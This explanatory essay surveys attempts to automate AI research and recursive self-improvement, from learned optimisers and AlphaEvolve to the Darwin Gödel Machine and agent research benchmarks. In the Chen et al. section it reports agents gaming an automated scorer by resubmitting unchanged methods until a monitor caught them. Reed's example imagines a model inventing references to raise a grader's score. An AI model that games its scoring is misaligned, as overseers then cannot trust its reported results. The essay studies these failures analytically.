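A learned optimiser is itself a neural network, so other learned optimisers can train it. Luke Metz and colleagues tried this in 2021, starting with a population of random optimisers. Progress was slow at first and then sped up, because better optimisers were also better at training themselves. This was a feedback loop, so the second link can hold on a small scale. But the result was a good optimiser for the practice problems. The setup did not reward finding a new kind of problem or a better kind of network, so there was little left to gain once the program optimised well.

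In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used a method called neural architecture search to look for better network designs. A small "controller" network proposed a design, the proposed network was trained, and the controller received its accuracy on unfamiliar images as feedback. The search tested 12,800 designs on 800 graphics chips, and the best was 0.09 percentage points more accurate than the best comparable human design. The same method also found a new memory unit for networks that process language, which outperformed the type of unit inside the controller. Zoph and Le could have rebuilt the controller with the new unit, but they would have gained little, because nearly all the computing went into training the candidate networks, and a better controller would still have needed those results.

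Later versions needed far less computing. In 2019, though, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing designs at random from the same set did about as well as several leading search methods. Much of the achievement had come from the people who chose a set with so many good designs in it.

Esteban Real and colleagues, also at Google, tried to remove this human contribution with AutoML-Zero (2020). It began with empty programs, changed them at random using only basic mathematical operations, and kept those that best classified tiny images. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, along with several later refinements. This is impressive for a search that started from empty programs, but most of what it found was decades old. Good programs are so rare that the search had to test an enormous number of candidates, so each test had to be tiny. In 2023, a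 Google team used a similar search to find a practical optimiser, Lion, but started the search from a good human-designed one. Lion reduced the computing needed to train some image models up to fivefold, but on language models it did about as well as the standard optimiser or only somewhat better.

The strongest result from a narrow core came from Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, published in *Nature*. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards. A learning rule determines how the agent changes in response to what happens, and experts usually design it by hand. Oh and colleagues instead used a neural network as the rule, starting with a random one. They gave it to a large population of agents, each in its own game, and adjusted it to improve the agents' scores. They found one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari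 games. It matched or beat leading human-designed rules, including on games not used to discover it. Adding more varied and difficult games produced a stronger rule, Disco103.

This is good evidence that a narrow system can do a part of AI research that once took experts years of trial and error. Finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's chips, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Gaspard, an independent researcher, also tested it on six small tasks, with five agents per task and 4 million steps of practice for each. DQN, a human-designed algorithm from 2015, did better on four of them. The test used much smaller networks and less practice than DeepMind's evaluation, so it may understate how well the newer rule performs, but it does show that Disco103 isn't better on every task.

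The gains didn't compound because Disco103 trains agents to play games, and a better Atari player can't help anyone find a better learning rule. People also had to supply the games. Gaspard tried using 16 randomly generated games instead, a step towards removing this dependence. Agents that learned with the resulting rule did better than agents with an untrained rule on all 26 test games, but worse than DQN on most.

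### What made Go different

AlphaGo suggests that narrow systems could go much further. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version, to illustrate Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It started without any human games, played itself millions of times and within days surpassed the versions that had beaten the world's best players. But it did not get better at learning. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents*, people designed its learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout.

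AlphaGo Zero's method relied on Go's exact rules and clear winners, which research mostly lacks. It also relied on games that take very little compute to simulate. Self-play provides an opponent that is always at the right level, because it improves at the same rate as the player.

Researchers can sometimes turn a research problem into a game of this kind. Most of the computing in neural networks is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi and colleagues (2022) represented this task as a three-dimensional block of numbers. Their program, AlphaTensor, subtracts a simple pattern from the block on each turn and loses a point each time, so it scores best by reaching zero in as few turns as possible. Any sequence of turns that reaches zero gives a correct multiplication method, and a shorter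 sequence gives a faster one. AlphaDev, from *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), builds a sorting program one machine instruction at a time and scores points for correct sorting and for speed. Programmers now use some of its results in real software, according to Scientific American.

Whole research projects are harder to turn into games, partly because experiments take so much computing time. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in its first three days. In one of the smallest recent setups for automated research, each experiment trains a tiny language model for five minutes on a single chip. Running 4.9 million of those experiments would take 47 years on one chip, or 17 days on a thousand, which a large AI company could afford. But the company couldn't run millions of experiments on its largest models, since a single training run can take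 months. A system that learned research this way would have to learn from small models, and it would only be useful if what it learned also held for large ones.

The other obstacle is the difficulty of scoring research decisions, which buying more chips would not remove. A trained model's error is a reasonable score for a change to its training code, but a poor one for a choice of research question. For example, rechecking Kaplan's scaling result would have looked like a waste of computing power if Kaplan had been right. To train a system on such decisions, someone would have to say how much credit each one deserved, and researchers disagree about that.

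### General models inside a narrow search

AlphaEvolve, announced by Google DeepMind in May 2025, overcomes another limit of the earlier programs, which could search only among options that people had defined. It uses general language models, versions of Google's Gemini, to propose changes to code. A computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for the models' next attempts. The search still has a narrow goal, but because the models contain extensive knowledge of programming and mathematics, a much larger share of the changes are worth trying.

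*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaTensor a "specialist" and AlphaEvolve more like a "generalist". AlphaEvolve did better on the problem AlphaTensor was built for, matrix multiplication. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. For matrices of that size, AlphaTensor had improved on Strassen's method only in binary arithmetic.

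AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it made one important step in Gemini's computations 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. This completes the feedback loop once, but the gain is small. Halving the training time would take 69 such savings in a row, and the easiest ones probably come first. Faster training also doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at proposing changes. The system's technical paper describes the gains as moderate and says the feedback loop takes months. Ord thinks generation times of this kind will limit growth.

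A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described much wider use. Google's engineers now use the system regularly to design AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a task that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are Google's own examples, presumably among its best, and they don't include a new figure for Gemini's training time. But they show that a narrow search can be useful in many fields if a general model makes the proposals. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

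People still do the part that resembles choosing a research question. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes an expert who provides the instructions, the starting code and the scoring program. Experts often don't know in advance what to ask for. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

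Google researchers used AlphaEvolve on "probes", small classifiers that monitor what is happening inside a language model. It closed about half the gap in error between a basic probe and the best one possible. The researchers still had to supervise it, though less closely than Lenat did with his morning inspections. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a routine in which they ran a small search, worked out why performance on fresh data lagged behind the score, ran a larger search and then fixed new computing bottlenecks.

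*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct attempt at self-improvement. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof before each rewrite of its own code, but this system uses a test instead. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent examines its record on a set of programming tasks, identifies a missing feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. It keeps every version that can still edit code, including mediocre ones, because a later breakthrough may build on one of them.

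After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On a second benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. So the better agents were better at making further improvements, which supports the second link more directly than AlphaEvolve's 1% does.

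However, the language model inside the agent stayed the same. The run improved the software around it, adding such things as tools for editing single lines and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. These improvements also worked with a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both agents, the original solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But better software around a model can only draw out abilities that the model already has, and the run was expensive and took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work. Retraining would be the real test of the second link, because it would let the loop improve the model that produces the ideas.

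The Darwin Gödel Machine also depended on an overlap between its test and its way of improving itself, since both involved coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent judged on its poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself, so a narrow focus on programming helped self-improvement get started. Their successor system can also rewrite the procedure it uses to invent improvements. It roughly matched its predecessor at coding and did much better on tasks such as reviewing papers, but they say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. That measure is close to what Chalmers called G′, the ability to produce able successors, and is a better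 target for self-improvement than an agent's own test score.

### An old narrow method against a new general one

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent experiment with the training of a small language model for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, which sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent had just 630 lines of code to work on and a single measure to improve. The model it tuned was much smaller and weaker than the one doing the research, so the agent wasn't improving itself. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to use agents this way on its own models, and calls the remaining difficulties "just engineering".

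Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the family of methods that includes neural architecture search. He answered that the older search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. The disagreement matters for the first link because, as *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues, agents that only adjusted numbers within a fixed design would add little to classical tools.

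In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the two approaches on Karpathy's task. They automatically extracted 14 settings from his code, such as the learning rates and the number of layers, and chose a range for each by hand. Classical programs searched within those ranges, while language models either did the same or edited the code freely. Each method had 24 hours of training time, and the researchers ran it three times. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. Karpathy's original settings scored about 0.991.

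| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES, a classical method | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE, a classical method | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with a very small language model | 0.9766 | 13% |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

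Ferreira and colleagues correctly conclude that language models on their own don't beat the best classical methods. But the difference between TPE and Claude Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of the typical variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. The tie is still striking because TPE dates from 2011 and uses no information about neural networks except the scores of its earlier attempts, while Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest general models in early 2026. Models released since then may do better.

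The language models did worst when they had to choose numbers within fixed ranges. Two language-model methods ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random choice, although they were given every earlier failure. The classical methods kept track of which settings avoided running out of memory. But TPE, a classical method, could compete only because someone had already reduced the problem to 14 numbers with sensible limits. The best method was a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 received the current estimates from CMA-ES, another classical method, and proposed the settings in about 30% of trials.

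This probably describes the first link reasonably well at present. A narrow program can do excellent research once someone has defined the options and how to score them. General models are most valuable for the work that comes before that.

### Contests between specialists and general models

Even if a specialised research system is possible, a company needs a reason to build one when it could use a general model. There have been few direct comparisons of the two in research, but several in neighbouring fields.

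The clearest comparison between specialised and general models comes from competitive programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave its general reasoning model o1 extra training in programming and added strategies that engineers had written by hand, such as generating thousands of programs for each part of a problem and using tests to choose among them. The resulting model, o1-ioi, scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. When OpenAI raised the number of allowed submissions from 50 per problem to 10,000, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

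In February 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, its next general model, had scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 submissions and none of the handwritten strategies. During training, o3 had learned by itself to write a slow, simple program and check the answers of its fast program against it. Later that year, a system built from OpenAI's general models outscored all but five human contestants at the 2025 Olympiad, again without special training for the event.

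In mathematics, too, specialised systems did well first and general models then scored higher. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. AlphaProof could learn by a method descended from AlphaZero's because it wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. This gave it exact rules and a reliable score, as in Go. But people had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session.

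Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems in 2025 too. Lean checks proofs automatically, so nobody needed to trust a human marker. But Aristotle also combined formal search with a language model's informal reasoning, much as the best method in the tuning contest combined CMA-ES with Opus 4.6.

An older case is BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg trained for finance in 2023 on a mixture that was about half financial text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. But other researchers soon found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Bloomberg announced its model, did better on most of the financial tests they tried. On questions that required calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT got 43% right and GPT-4 got more than two-thirds right.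 BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people and companies in financial documents.

In each case the general model was newer or had used far more computing, so these results don't prove that breadth itself helped. A fair test would give both approaches the same amount of computing. In comparisons closer to that, the specialist wins, as BloombergGPT did against models of its own size. On the programming site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1,673. Its specialised version, o1-ioi, reached 2,214, and the next general model, o3, reached 2,724. Specialising therefore seems to give a real but temporary lead.

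A temporary lead in AI research could still be valuable, especially if a company used it to build its next model sooner. But the company would probably get that lead by training a general model further, as OpenAI did to make o1-ioi. That specialist inherited most of the general model's abilities.

Reinforcement learning methods have also become more general. Researchers used to choose different algorithms for board games, robots and tasks with rare rewards, and adapting one to a new field took a lot of expertise and computing. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) presents Dreamer, a single algorithm that outperforms specialised ones on a wide range of tasks, using the same settings for all of them. But like AlphaZero's method, it produces a separate narrow system for each task, so its success isn't evidence against specialised systems in the way that o3's is.

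### Where specialists still lead

Specialised systems remain well ahead in some fields. General language models can explain how AlphaFold works and can run it, but biologists who need a protein's structure still use AlphaFold or another specialised model. Stockfish, a chess program, would easily beat any general language model that had to choose its own moves. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a specialised neural network into regular service in 2025.

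Training on a broad range of text helps very little in these fields. A protein's structure is a set of coordinates, and AlphaFold 2 learned to predict them from about 170,000 laboratory-measured structures and the genetic sequences of related proteins. Training a language model on law and history as well gives it no advantage at this task. Each field also has results against which a system can be scored, in the form of measured structures, finished games or the next day's weather.

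Parts of AI research are like this, such as tuning 14 numerical settings or finding a learning rule from the scores of thousands of game-playing agents. But most AI research consists of text and code, which general models already handle well, and much of it has no known answers to check results against. For the numerical parts, a company can let a general model use a specialist as a tool, as Ferreira and colleagues did with CMA-ES. This provides the specialist's advantages while keeping the general model's other abilities.

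## Controlled tests of AI agents on machine-learning research

In a controlled test, researchers give an AI agent a task, a budget and a deadline, and compare its results with people's. Such tests are mostly evidence about the first link, because they show which research skills a machine can have. The agents in recent tests run on general language models, so their failures are better evidence about narrow systems than their successes are. If a model trained on text about nearly every subject still can't do some part of research, wide knowledge isn't enough for that part.

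### Engineering with a fixed score

METR's RE-Bench (2024) tested AI agents and human experts on seven automatically scored machine-learning engineering problems. One problem resembles a miniature Chinchilla project, in which participants use much smaller runs to work out the best design for a training run. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts made better use of extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

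Anthropic runs a simpler test on each new model, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes. Claude receives code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, lists the average speed-ups:

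| Model | Date | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Claude has therefore gone far beyond what a person does in a working day, and this kind of optimisation can plainly be automated. However, Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Gemini by only 1%, on code that Google's engineers had presumably already worked hard to improve. The human figure also doesn't show how far an expert would get in a week, which matters because the RE-Bench experts improved so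 much with time.

Agents do less well when the measure of success is fixed but reaching a good score takes more steps. In PostTrainBench, they try to improve a small, freely available language model's performance on a given test by training it further. According to Clark, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had a fixed time limit, but it suggests that making training code faster is easier to automate than deciding what to train a model on.

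### Reproducing published papers

Replication tests supply a question and an answer, and the agent has to get from one to the other. In CORE-Bench, the agent receives a paper's code and data and has to install the right software, run the code and find the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of its creators declared the benchmark solved.

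*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, from scratch and without the original code. The papers' authors helped to divide the work into 8,316 separately marked tasks. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average, and on a subset of the papers no model beat a group of people with doctorates in machine learning. Two simple agents gained little after their first hour, so *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) stopped its own agents after an hour.

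These scores are from April 2025, several model generations ago, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Agents' scores on CORE-Bench rose from a similar level to nearly full marks in 15 months, although that benchmark tests rerunning existing code, which is a much easier task.

People who organise replications still don't trust an agent's own report that it has succeeded. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), the agent has to record evidence for each result and pass a set of checks before it can mark that result as matched. *RECLAIM* (2026) describes a public challenge at ICML 2026 whose organisers told their AI judge to treat the agents' self-assessments as untrusted. The organisers also rechecked every claim that a paper was wrong.

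Even perfect replication would leave much of research untested, because the original authors have already chosen the question and the agent can stop once it matches their result. An agent that faithfully replicated Kaplan's scaling study would have copied its learning-rate schedule and reached the same mistaken conclusion.

### Inventing methods for a given goal

Two Anthropic projects gave agents a goal and let them invent the method. In the first, from April 2026, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. However, their result didn't carry over cleanly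 to models of the size Anthropic sells.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger project, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as flattering users, making unsupported claims and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate program. Agents could see what the others had tried and build on their code.

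The agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, and a method that failed on any one of them scored zero. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, every human method either failed to score above zero or harmed the model's other abilities, which a single trial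 run might have revealed. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to whether agents need human judgement. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. So agents may not need help choosing a promising method once people have specified the problem, as they did here by deciding which failures mattered and how to measure them. The agents also stayed close to the existing literature. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach.

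The monitoring program detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic also exploited its scoring system. The remedy in both cases was an outside check.

Chen and colleagues also offer a little evidence on the second link. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated test of behaviour to 65%. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. A model can therefore do useful work on a stronger successor, but this is only part of a feedback loop, because better behaviour doesn't make the successor a better researcher.

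### Writing whole papers

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, went further by letting its system choose the research question. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of language-model agents that start from a broad topic, propose ideas and check them against published work. The system then builds a simple working experiment, tunes its settings, runs the main study and tests which parts of the method matter. At each stage it tries several versions of the code in parallel and develops the most promising. Finally, it writes the paper.

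The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which. One paper received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. The workshop's standard was fairly low. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

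People also made some of the most important decisions. The system produced about forty ideas, and the team picked three, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. Nobody edited the papers, but a professor's choice of what to pursue and what to discard is part of the research. The experiment shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but it doesn't show that the system can recognise which of its papers are acceptable.

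The successful paper tested a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways, and found that it didn't work. This suited a workshop about disappointing results. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, which could make the results unreliable.

Later models seem to do better. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer, which gave higher scores to papers from newer models. On papers published after its training data ended, the reviewer predicted conference decisions with 66% accuracy, on a measure where guessing gives about 50%. Human reviewers do no better on this measure, so the trend is encouraging for automation, but any single verdict is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

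### Six days on an unpublished question

Peer review is a noisy test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two committees judged the same papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

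Their alternative is a "shadow evaluation". They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters directly. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old.

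Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on language models, further credit for chips, and unrestricted internet access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and request reviews from several AI tools. The human authors scored the results as conference submissions, from 1 to 6. They gave the personality paper a 2 (rejection) and the alarm paper a 1 (strong rejection).

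The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The researchers who wrote the original papers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty.

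Both agents committed too early. The one studying personality had set aside 42 hours to explore several methods, but it settled on the first after a quick test, five hours into the project. The other ruled out six approaches to the alarm in its first 14 hours, mostly using small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no advantage for this purpose. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

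The agents also left more than half of their language-model budgets unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, and someone had to tell it to continue each time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at judging how much they can do in an hour because their training text was written by people, who work far more slowly.

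The agents' poor response to criticism was perhaps their most revealing failure. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. For example, it objected that the personality traits were hand-picked and made the problem too easy. A good researcher would have used some principle to choose new traits, or redesigned the experiment. The agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, until the papers acknowledged their weaknesses but had little left to report.

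The team repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. This agent did find a real dataset that had changed over time, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred solutions and were co-authors of the evaluation. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they hadn't found an answer, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team has published the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others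 can check its interpretation. Bias probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, since both papers also broke the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, which may well do better.

### Whether judgement is a separate skill

The agents could do nearly everything except notice that a project was going wrong and change it. This may be a sign that they lack general intelligence, because people in many jobs have to abandon failing plans, estimate how long work will take and see what a criticism requires of them. Kirgis and colleagues point to similar weaknesses outside research. Epoch AI had leading models play a complicated board game 30 times, and they didn't improve even though they could keep notes. Models that do extremely well on technical tests can still fail trick questions, which require them to doubt the premise. If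 one general weakness causes all these failures, a system may need to become broadly more intelligent before it can do research alone. That would support the earlier objection that research requires breadth and count against the first link.

Anthropic raises the alternative that "research taste" is just another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. Its evidence comes from 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful detour. Given the work up to that point, various models proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Proposals from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

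Anthropic selected these moments because the person had chosen badly, which favours the models. In another 127 cases, where the person had chosen well, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is therefore better evidence than the 64%. It shows that judgement about the next step can improve in a few months, but not whether it can improve independently of general ability, because Mythos Preview was a stronger model overall.

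The shadow evaluations offer some hope that training could reward good judgement, because the AI reviewers were better at finding faults than the agents were at fixing them. A reliable AI reviewer could score many attempts at research, and agents could learn from the scores. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also points out that some research tasks are so hard to supervise that work can look convincing while containing errors that both people and agents miss. If the reviewer misses them too, training will reward agents for convincing work even when it is wrong.

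Clark thinks AI may be able to advance itself without much creativity. In his view, researchers mostly make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He thinks new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If so, a lack of judgement would slow the feedback loop without stopping it. The Chinchilla project fits this view poorly, because developers who kept scaling up by Kaplan's rule would have kept building models too large for the amount of text they learned from, and nothing would obviously have broken.

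To test which explanation is right, researchers could take two copies of one model and train only one of them further, entirely on research decisions in machine learning. That copy could practise choosing the next experiment, deciding when to abandon a project and, as Chen and colleagues suggest, forecasting whether a method will work before anyone runs it. Both copies would then write papers on new, unpublished questions, and reviewers would judge the papers without knowing which copy had written which. Both copies would also take tests of planning and judgement in unrelated work. This experiment would be more useful than waiting for better results from the next general model, which won't show which explanation is right because that model will probably also be better at board games and trick questions.

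If the trained copy began to produce publishable research while its other scores stayed the same, research judgement would look like a separate skill that a specialised system could learn. If its research improved only when its judgement elsewhere also improved, the skill would look like part of general intelligence. Even the first result would leave some doubt, because both copies would have started with a general model's knowledge. Removing that doubt would require repeating the experiment with a model that was poor at most other work from the start.

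## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields

People who expect an intelligence explosion often assume that once an AI system can do all of an AI company's machine-learning research, superintelligence will follow almost automatically. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that this step would be slow and would depend on the outside world. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves and that superintelligence is possible, so his disagreement is mainly about how the first would lead to the second.

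### Reed's argument from practice

Reed thinks AI systems become good at whatever they practise, and he sees little sign of a single underlying intelligence that improves every ability as it increases. His main evidence is the effort that now goes into practice environments, which are tasks with software that scores each attempt. Developers use them to train models by reinforcement learning. Reed says that at Mechanize, a company that sells environments, one engineer spends a week on each to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. If models picked up most skills without targeted training, AI companies would have little reason to buy environments made for such specific failures.

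Programming is unusual, Reed continues, because the text on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps involved for an AI to practise on. Nothing like GitHub, the site where programmers share code, exists for negotiating with a militia or persuading investors to fund a company. Reed compares training language models for such work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. As an example, he says Claude can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

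Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap either. AI researchers in an isolated data centre would have no way to check whether a simulated election or battlefield behaved like a real one. Some information also doesn't exist yet. Reed borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that people reveal what they want through the choices they make in a market, so a simulator has nothing to copy until they have made those choices.

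The isolated system would therefore have only its own tests to improve against, and Reed expects it to improve only on the tests. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose a company wants its AI to give better medical advice. It has no patients to test the advice on, so it uses a program that grades the advice out of 100. The AI's advice is sound and scores 70. A version that adds references scores 80, because good advice often cites research and the program rewards it. A version that invents references scores 90. The company keeps the version with the highest score, so it ends up with an AI that makes things up, and the rising scores make this look like progress.

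Something similar has happened in programming. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Maintainers can point this out, but an isolated company would have nobody to do the same for medicine or politics. Reed concludes that the company must either put its AI to work in the economy or recreate parts of the economy itself, perhaps by building factories and recording the workers.

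Reed's argument is stronger for some fields than for others. A court judgment is legal work as well as a description of it, and Reed grants that some legal, marketing and communications work resembles coding in that an AI company can learn from its own use of AI. GPT-3 also had many abilities it had not practised, which is a problem for the first step of his argument. Reed answers that such broad sets of abilities came from the earlier method of training ever larger models on internet text, and that he has seen no compelling evidence of reinforcement learning producing them. Experiments can test that part of his argument.

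### Patel's explosion through deployment

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reaches a similar conclusion from the way people learn at work in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job contains a hundred small tasks like this one, which change from day to day. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task.

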